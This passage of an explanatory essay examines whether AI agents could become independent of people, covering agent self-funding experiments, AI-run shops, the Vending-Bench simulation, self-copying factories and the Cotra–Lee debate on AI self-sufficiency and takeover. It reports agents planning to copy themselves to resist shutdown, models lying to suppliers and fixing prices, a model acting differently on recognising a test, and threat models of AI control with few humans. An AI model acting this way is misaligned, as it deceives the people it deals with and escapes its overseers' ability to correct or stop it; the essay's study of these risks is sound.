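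Good behaviour under those conditions fits both Lo and Zhao's model and Masumori's proposal, because the agents depended heavily on people who were watching them closely. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to relax the supervision without reducing the agents' dependence.

The proposal also leaves open whom an agent should depend on. The OpenLife agents developed a protocol for rescuing one another. If the group agrees that an agent's host computer has died, an encrypted copy of the agent may move to another machine. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this would be self-restoration, because the AI population would recover without people's help. Each agent would still have reason to keep on good terms with those it depends on, but more of them would be other agents, so people would have less support to withhold.

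## Can an AI agent support itself on the internet?

The OpenLife agents' plan for rescuing one another works only while somebody pays for the machines they move to. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn that money itself.

### What self-support requires

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, lists four properties that such an agent would need:

- **Operational independence.** It can work without real-time oversight.
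- **Resource autonomy.** It can pay its own way, without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move or copy itself to other computers, so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing well when conditions change.

An agent could acquire these properties in stages. Today a sponsor usually supplies the accounts and computing power, and can stop the agent by revoking its passwords. An agent that controlled its own money and covered its costs would no longer need the sponsor, but its hosting company could still switch it off. To survive that, it would need copies elsewhere, and new copies would have to appear faster than people removed old ones.

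None of this requires the agent to have goals of its own. The paper covers only agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, such as making money or staying in operation. It also predicts that many developers will keep a share of the income, either by sharing a wallet with the agent or by taxing its surplus. A developer who shared the wallet could still empty it to stop the agent.

### What an agent has to earn

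An agent breaks even when its expected income over some period at least equals its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

Here *R* is the agent's revenue. The costs are, in order, running the language model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

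The Chinese developer MiniMax has reported that one of its models costs about one dollar an hour to run in certain configurations. At that price, an agent that ran continuously would spend about $720 on the model in a 30-day month. The other amounts in this budget are illustrative.

| Monthly cost | Running all day | Running eight hours a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model | $720 | $240 |
| Outside tools | $50 | $50 |
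| Server and storage | $30 | $30 |
| Transaction fees | $28 | $28 |
| Failed attempts, at 10% of the model cost | $72 | $24 |
| **Total** | **$900** | **$372** |

The agent that runs all day has to earn $30 a day, while the one that sleeps most of the time has to earn $12.40. If both could earn $20 a day, the first would go broke and the second would build up savings. An agent may therefore do better by sleeping most of the time, if its income doesn't depend on how many hours it works.

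Income is harder to estimate. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which agents attempted real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and video games. The best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably. At that rate, an agent is paid for one job in 40, so if each attempt costs $3, that job must pay at least $120 to cover them all. Newer models may well succeed more often.

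The paper also cites a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At that rate it would earn about $860 a month, almost enough to run all day on the budget above. But this is one person's account of one week, and it doesn't include what the posts cost to produce.

Cheaper models would lower an agent's costs, but they might lower its income too. A customer who can rent the same model has little reason to pay an independent agent much more than the model costs to run. To make a profit, the agent would need something the customer couldn't get from the model directly, such as a reputation, an audience or useful contacts.

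Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media following and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a millionaire on paper through gifts and speculation. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and other people sent it units of a joke currency that then rose sharply in price. Most agents with their own wallets still depend on issuing such currencies, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, so one change in a platform's rules could end their income.

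### Six agents and 600 dollars

In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues tested whether six AI agents could earn enough to keep running. The test lasted about twelve weeks, starting in late March 2026. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one used a smaller model that ran locally. None had an assigned task. Each call to a model reduced the agent's budget.

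The initial balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents running. (The paper doesn't specify whether each agent received these sums or all six shared them.)

Early on, the first agent, sami, spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The software woke it every fiveminutes, including at night. Each waking cost only a few cents, but there were dozens of them. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it themselves.

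The agents' first attempts to attract attention also failed. They wrote many posts but got few responses, and they found many ways of earning money blocked. When the researchers mapped sami's memories by topic, an automatic labelling system named one cluster "Monetization Dead Ends". One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Another exposed a scam marketplace for freelance work, and the group warned the other agents.

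The agents then concentrated on writing that only they could produce. Around day 79, sami compiled its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance. This was the first outside income any OpenLife agent had earned without a task from the researchers. The book may have sold because a customer couldn't have got sami's account of its own existence by prompting the same model. But the buyer may just have been curious, and curiosity would be a poor basis for a steady income if many agents published such books.

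Besides paying the agents, people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. A seventh agent changed the code under human oversight. Masumori and colleagues explain that an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet on its own, so people had to stand in for services that don't yet exist.

They attribute the lack of income partly to these outside barriers and partly to the agents' own weaknesses. The models were good at solving problems they were given, but much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed, because the agents never worked without the barriers. It does show that an agent can have a reason to acquire resources, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect of many agents, without being able to acquire them.

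The agents began to act more often on their own initiative. The researchers classified an agent's message on the chat service Discord as spontaneous if nobody had messaged the agent in the previous 15 minutes. Such messages were very rare at first. In late April the researchers removed the instructions against self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels in the agents' transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply.

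The new instructions confound this result. A language model told that it is a living thing is likely to write like one, whether or not it has to support itself. The researchers also added tools and changed the agents' memory during the experiment, and the agents could find out what the project was about. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions plausibly caused much of the change. To separate the effects, they would have needed a second group of agents with the same budget and the old instructions.

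### Shops with an AI manager

Running a shop is a more ordinary way to earn money. The AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs have tested this in Project Vend, where an agent called Claudius, which used Anthropic's models, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

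In the second phase, Claudius had newer models and better tools. It could always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare. However, Anthropic does not report the cost of running the models alongside these profits, so the profits do not establish that Claudius met the break-even condition.

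Claudius also got an AI manager, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

People remained closely involved. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. One employee stopped the agents from agreeing to a type of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958. Another intervened when Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

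By August 2025, seven such vending machines were in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Charging for this work makes the accounts more realistic, because a shop can look profitable when people work for it for free.

Customers who wanted to trick the agent did much more damage. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in which Claudius started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

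In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to running a shop open to the public. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna calculated that the shop, Andon Market, needed to take about $500 a day to break even, half of which would cover rent. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time Bloomberg reported on it, according to a Ukrainian summary of the report, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a reporter's account under a headline describing no customers and fast losses.

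Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an agent called Mona managing human baristas. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-off set-up costs, so a loss at that stage was normal for a new business.

The café's finances were worse in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's use of its language model cost at least as much as the café took in, even before paying for coffee, rent or wages. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026) describes one likely cause. Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were going to waste in the summer. Customers who came in for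 lunch found only a wrapped chocolate ball and left.

These results don't show that every agent would fail in business. Many human owners lose money on new shops and cafés, and Andon Labs opened its own to learn where agents go wrong, not to make a profit. An online business would also avoid the rent and most of the wages. But Andon Market, the café and OpenLife provided no example in 2026 of an agent that covered its own costs.

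### Profits in a simulation

Agents do much better in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending business. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

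The September 2026 results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) are averages of six runs per model. The last column below subtracts the starting money and the price of using the model for the year.

| Model | Final balance | Cost of using the model | Gain after both deductions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
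| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three would comfortably cover their computing costs if real customers behaved like simulated ones. They could also improve a lot, since a good strategy could earn about $63,000 by the benchmark's estimate. But in the simulation, an employer provides the machine, a storage address and a bank account, and no nearby shops compete for customers.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on the benchmark. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recalled a paper about the benchmark and how the simulation calculated demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed small orders and so missed wholesale discounts. Its score may therefore be a poor measure of how well it would run a real business.

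Some of the profits came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games against other models. Opus 5.5 considered such agreements about thirty times and always rejected them.

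These lies weren't self-serving, since they served the models' assigned goal of maximising the balance. An agent that had to support itself would have a similar incentive to lie, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that it might drift into spam or fraud if they paid better than honest work. The results do not suggest that this drift is inevitable, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money and Andon Labs found that it never lied.

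### Identity, money, contracts and hosting

An agent that is good at business would still have to open accounts. Many websites ask for a phone number or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software. Masumori and colleagues found that such checks shut out agents acting for themselves, although many of the same services accept agents as tools for human users. Better models may solve more puzzles, but a phone contract or an identity document still has to be in a person's name.

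The law generally requires banks to verify who their customers are, and an AI agent has no legal identity to verify. It can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a bank account, and some companies already sell access to language models and cloud computers for cryptocurrency. An agent could therefore, in principle, earn and spend without a bank.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* calls such wallets necessary because nobody can disable them at the level of the underlying network. This argument is strong for bitcoin but weaker for tokens that track the dollar, which are more practical for paying bills, because the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. Companies that sell computing power can also refuse a customer.

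Contracts depend on people more directly. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, obtained the permits and became the legal employer of the staff. Luna interviewed the two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees their pay and legal protections. According to bzh.life, people at Andon Labs sort out the wages if Luna cancels a shift. A landlord or employee who has a dispute with Luna can therefore sue Andon Labs.

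Courts look for a responsible person or company when an AI system causes harm. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. Air Canada was likewise held responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Assigning responsibility would be harder if an agent had changed its own code and kept running after its developer was no longer involved.

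One proposal would give such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them, freeze their funds or require them to carry insurance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that full legal personhood could let people escape blame by acting through an agent, and recommends that anyone who deploys or profits from the agent remain liable. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law might already allow software to control a limited liability company after its human members withdraw. Other scholars dispute this. Even if he is right, a person has to set up the company, and it needs a registered agent with a physical address to receive legal papers.

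Hosting is the most immediate weakness, because a provider can shut down an agent even if it has paid all its bills. An agent could try to avoid this by spreading copies of itself across several providers and countries. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had become much better at simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves, but judged that they were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

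*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that control by providers and governments would make self-supporting agents rarer but not impossible. This is plausible, but an agent hiding from that control would find it harder to earn money legally. Customers want a seller with a stable name, a record of good work and somewhere to send complaints, and these also help a provider or a court find the agent. Crime depends less on a public reputation, and criminals already rent servers under false names. Identity checks may therefore be a greater obstacle to law-abiding agents than to criminal ones.

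An agent could also pay someone to open accounts and sign contracts for it in their own name. Online services already let agents hire people for physical tasks, and this might take less work than delivering a parcel. The agent would still depend on people, but it could replace anyone who left. Its developer might then have no more control over it than anyone else.

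## What would it take for machines to run without people?

If no people were left, AI agents would have nobody to hire, and machines would have to make their own replacements. Many people have doubted that a machine could do this even in principle.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists the usual objections to machines that copy themselves. One is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself. For example, an assembly line makes cars, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. Because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

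The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the late 1940s. His machine has three working parts and a tape:

- The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a tape describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, starts and stops the other two.
- The tape, *f*(A + B + C), describes the three working parts but not itself.

As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains, the controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows the original tape to build a second constructor, copier and controller, and the duplicate tape goes into the new machine. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the machine copies it as well as following its instructions. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying the whole molecule before dividing and reading parts of it to make proteins.

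Von Neumann worked out the details of his self-reproducing machine only for an imaginary grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states. One machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and according to *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. He also described a physical version, but only informally. It sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part the tape specifies, and throws it back if not.

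That version leaves out fuel and self-repair. It is also supplied with ready-made parts, which can hide most of the difficulty. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that makes a working copy of itself just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Somebody else did nearly all the work of building that copy. Von Neumann showed that self-copying involves no contradiction, but how hard it is in practice depends on where the parts come from.

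### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). A rocket would deliver a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Robots would melt soil into paving, dig up more soil around the edge, and carry it to a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the extracted materials into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its components every year, enough for one copy of itself.

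The group chose both the hundred-tonne mass and the copying time as trial values. The mass was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions and lay within the range of earlier estimates. The plan therefore describes a possible factory but gives little evidence about how fast a real one could copy itself.

Self-copying makes such a project worthwhile. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites an estimate that a 100-tonne lunar plant unable to copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. If each factory built one copy a year after the first year, there would be 512 factories after ten years, together producing 51,200 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary calculate that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in the same time if the factories cooperated on each copy, because every new machine would start work sooner.

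All this requires closure. Freitas and Zachary divide it into matter, energy and information, since a factory also needs power and control. It must make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Designers who find a part that the factory can't make have to add a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose that each part in the design requires *r* further parts on average. A design that starts with 1,000 parts then grows to

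1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*),

provided that *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5 the design ends with 2,000 parts, and at *r* = 0.9 with 10,000. If *r* is 1 or more, it never ends.

Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves estimated closure at 90 to 96%. The rest was "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. At 96% closure by mass, each copy of a 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth. Growing from one factory to 1,024 would take 4,092 imported tonnes. If Earth could send only 4 tonnes a year, the population would grow by one factory a year, however productive the existing ones were. If the shipments stopped, copying would stop, and the existing factories would run down as their imported parts wore out.

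The last few per cent can also cost more than all the rest. Freitas and Zachary estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to extract every chemical element in its own parts. For an element *n*, the mass of soil per unit of product is

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ),

where *O*ₙ is the element's share of the product, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil and *E*ₙ is the fraction that the process recovers. Suppose that copper makes up 0.1% of a machine and 0.001% of the soil, and that the process recovers 93% of it. Each kilogram of machine then takes about 108 kilograms of soil. If one pass through the plant can recover every element, the scarcest one sets the total.

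| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kg of product | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| Average US consumption, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| US industry, in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

All three mixes reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Freitas and Zachary concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might well be cheaper, and that a factory with no imports should use only a few common elements.

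These figures cover only the supply of elements. A factory with plenty of silicon still has to turn it into chips. Each machine that prints today's most advanced chips weighs more than the whole lunar seed and contains roughly 100,000 parts. A self-copying factory could use simpler chips, but those could not run the kind of AI system that might replace its human supervisors.

Later papers on lunar industry differ on how much closure to require at the start. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information as the critical issue. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years, starting with remotely operated machines that cannot fully copy themselves. Each generation would make more of the next one's parts, and the final system would include at least 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid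 robots. This plan is easier to start, but the machines would depend on people throughout the 20 years.

### A printer that makes half its parts

The RepRap project has tried self-copying on a much smaller scale. RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects from melted plastic, including parts for another RepRap. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes a RepRap that printed a set of its own plastic parts, which Sells assembled into a working copy. The copy then printed one of its own parts.

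By Sells's count, the machine made 48% of its own parts, excluding screws and other fasteners. He thought a redesign could raise this to 67%, and that three new print heads, for resin, a conductive metal and flexible plastic, could raise it to 94%. He did not expect the printer to make its motors, cables, heating element or some of its electronics until the far future. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% on its website and said that future versions would print their own circuits, though not the chips.

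These percentages count parts, while the lunar figures measure mass, so they are not comparable. Neither measures how hard the parts are to make. A plastic bracket and a microchip each count as one part, even though making a chip requires a whole industry and a bracket can be printed from a spool of plastic.

Trying to raise the percentage also made the printer worse. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), the early designers avoided bought parts even when this produced a less robust machine that was fiddly to calibrate. A manufacturer with access to shops would normally buy the better part, so few engineers have a commercial reason to accept a worse machine to make it more independent.

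RepRap's designers intended the printer to depend on people. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, point out that nearly all living things depend on other species, and that only a few rock-dwelling microbes can live alone. They borrow Butler's comparison with clover and bees. The printer makes parts accurately and tirelessly, and people, whose hands are more skilful, assemble them. In return, people get useful printed objects, as bees get nectar. Dependence worked well as a way of multiplying, and about 4,500 machines existed within two and a half years.

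### A thousand tasks with rare exceptions

A lunar factory can stockpile imported bearings, but it can't stockpile a technician. Suppose that keeping an industry going involves 1,000 separate tasks, and that in any month machines can handle each one without human help with a probability of 99.9%. If the tasks fail independently, the chance that nobody is needed that month is

0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

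The machines are almost perfectly reliable at each task, but on average one task a month still needs a person. The chance of getting through a whole year without human help is about six in a million. If each task were 99.99% reliable, the chance of getting through a month without help would rise to 90%.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because a failed task is not always fatal. A population of machines could use stored supplies for a while or try another method. If every task had a backup that also worked 99.9% of the time and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance of getting through a month without human help would rise to 99.9%. But backups often fail at the same time as the systems they are meant to replace. When San Francisco lost power, Waymo's cars all needed help at once, and a backup that relied on the same electricity or the same AI model would give little protection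 against that kind of failure.

### Cotra's milestone

Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficiency as a target for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) because people keep disagreeing about whether "artificial general intelligence" has already arrived. She counts an AI population as self-sufficient only if it can keep multiplying indefinitely.

To stay switched on, such a population would have to run and repair power stations, data centres and the robots that maintain them. At first it could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To grow further, it would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, put up buildings and add power supplies. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for exhausted materials and protection against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

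Cotra's definition depends on what has been deployed as well as what AI could do. If robots could run power stations but people still ran most of them, the machines might not take over in time. She expects the AI industry to adopt automation within a couple of years after it becomes possible, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. This is more plausible for AI companies than for mines and electricity networks, though she adds that AI companies could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that automated too slowly.

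In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three thresholds for any industry. At "adequacy", output would no longer fall to zero if all the people left. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, as it would in chess. She thought AI research was close to adequacy, but expected the whole process of producing AI, from mines to chips, to reach it later.

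Adequacy alone would not keep a machine population going, because machines wear out. Suppose that factories make their own mass in new equipment every year and that equipment lasts ten years. The stock adds 100% a year and loses 10%. If losing all human workers cut output by 95%, the factories would still run, but they would add only 5% a year while losing 10%, so the stock would shrink by 5% a year.

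### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, in his published conversation with her, gives a median estimate of 50 years. He puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

They disagree mainly about bodies, since Lee would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary intelligence within ten years.

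Touch is one difficulty. A robot has to apply the right force to pick up an object without crushing it, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, mentions a common reply that robot hands might use other kinds of sensor, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee concedes that if robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs and still get most tasks done.

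Durability matters more to Lee's forecast. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out can't replace a worker. Lee saw something similar with Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. They worked well when he visited six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits have held them back. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

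The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know how to keep a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that future systems may learn fast enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second argument matters more, since nobody can train a system in advance for faults that have not yet occurred.

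It is less certain whether automation would be profitable. Lee says that replacing a chip factory's staff would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand, so anything that helped it build and staff new factories would be very profitable. Lee agrees that new factories would be profitable, but doubts that a lack of routine labour is holding them back. Collier adds that the incentive to automate is weaker for the thousands of obscure products that chip factories use. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make those too, much as one language model learned to write essays, answer questions and program.

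Robots may not be the only route. Cotra suggests that very capable AI systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might achieve closure far more easily than an industry does, since bacteria already achieve it using common elements. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers who build excellent aeroplanes still can't build a bird that lands on a branch. Disagreement about this route accounts for part of the gap between the forecasts, and evidence about robots does almost nothing to resolve that disagreement.

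### Robots and chip factories

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity and few do useful work.

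Denain and Rivière's April 2026 analysis supports Cotra on one point. If robots became useful enough that demand surged, factory capacity would not limit production for long. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

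Those numbers are for robots with fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the motors that move joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers copied that design, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers, and manufacturers would be able to build fewer robots, at least for a time.

How long the robots last matters as much as how many the factories make, because once output is steady, the number in service equals annual output multiplied by average lifetime in years.

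| Annual output | In service if each lasts one year | In service if each lasts five years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 million | 3 million | 15 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 50 million |

There is little public evidence about how long robots last. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. That is less than a full-time employee works in a year, and the robots did a single repetitive job. Figure said the forearm failed more often than any other part. This fits Lee's concern, though it describes an early model.

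Prices have fallen faster. In July 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid starting at $5,900, and that October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot. An employee can remotely guide the 1X robot through chores it has not learned, so customers are partly paying for human labour. The cost of a robot's work also depends on how long the robot lasts. A $20,000 robot costs $10 an hour before repairs and electricity if it lasts 2,000 working hours, but $100 an hour if it lasts 200.

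In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails already carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software schedules each step. People mostly install, adjust and repair the machines, which is the work that Lee expects to remain.

In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first advanced factory in Arizona from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production still began at the end of 2024. The delay supports Lee's claim that textbooks and machines are not enough without unwritten knowledge. The recovery shows that this knowledge can spread within a few years, but it spread through people who already had it, and Lee's thought experiment assumes that those people are all gone.

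### An industrial explosion

Some researchers expect automation to speed up industry far beyond these estimates. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, microscopic machines take over, and the amount of physical labour might double within days.

They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. AI guidance would double each worker's output, better management would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. (The product is 12, which they round down.) During this stage, industry would need more manual workers than before, even though AI systems would make most of the decisions.

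In the second stage, they argue, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from data on US industry in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The world economy now takes more than 20 years to double.

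Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and express limited confidence in its conclusions. The lunar factory's copying time matches the paper's yearly doubling but does not confirm it, because the NASA group picked that copying time as a trial value.

Lee's objections apply here too. He thinks changes in the physical world nearly always take longer than people expect, because they need capital, permits and many small adjustments to the plan. Wartime production is a partial test of this. Denain and Rivière report that US output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year during the Second World War, although building the industry from almost nothing took four years despite government money and great urgency. Output of one product can therefore grow that fast, but the rubber industry drew steel, machinery and workers from the rest of the economy, and an economy that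 doubles as a whole has no other source for them.

The slowest essential part to make would also limit how fast a system of self-reproducing machines could grow. If most machines could double in a year but chip-making equipment took three, the whole system would slow towards doubling every three years once it had used up its spare chips. Managers could speed up the slow part by giving it more resources, unless the delay came from testing or from skills that take time to learn. Doubling every three years would still be extraordinarily fast. The objections therefore concern how soon an industrial explosion could start, and how fast it would go, more than whether machines that made all their own parts would multiply quickly.

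### When machines need only a few thousand people

Full self-sufficiency may come too late to be the most useful warning. Cotra points out that AI systems could conceivably take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work. They would need to be self-sufficient only if they were to kill everyone and survive.

She guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Nobody has made a careful count. The number also depends on which people one counts, since a chip engineer needs food, and the farmer who grows it needs fuel and a doctor.

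Cotra argues that the danger would change if the number of people needed to keep the machines running fell to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or coerced people would be enough. At $50,000 a year each, 20 million workers would cost a trillion dollars annually, more than almost any government could spend on such a project. Five thousand would cost $250 million, which a large company could afford. A criminal gang might be able to coerce a few hundred people, but coercing 20 million would take something like a state.

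Lee doubts that the number could fall so low while people were still needed, because the remaining human tasks would be scattered around the world. He also argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, AI systems could use a thousand unreliable robots instead and keep replacing them. Cotra answers that she has in mind millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the work the robots can't. Lee still thinks far more people would be needed, perhaps millions or tens of millions.

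They agree more closely about skill. Lee thinks an AI system could run a society a decade or more before robots could do everything, by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them. He hopes people would refuse, but unskilled workers who follow instructions are easy to replace, so one worker's refusal would have little effect.

A few thousand specialists would be in a stronger position. If only 5,000 people could repair the machines that print chips, a strike by most of them would stop production, and a government could protect them more easily than millions of people. Their power would last until somebody recorded what they knew and used it to train a machine to do the repairs, or to guide an unskilled worker through them by earpiece.

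## What evidence would show a move towards independence?

If a company trained machines to do the work of its last human specialists, people outside it might not notice for years. They would need measurements of how much AI systems still depend on people, and separate evidence of whether those systems act for themselves.

### People needed per unit of computing

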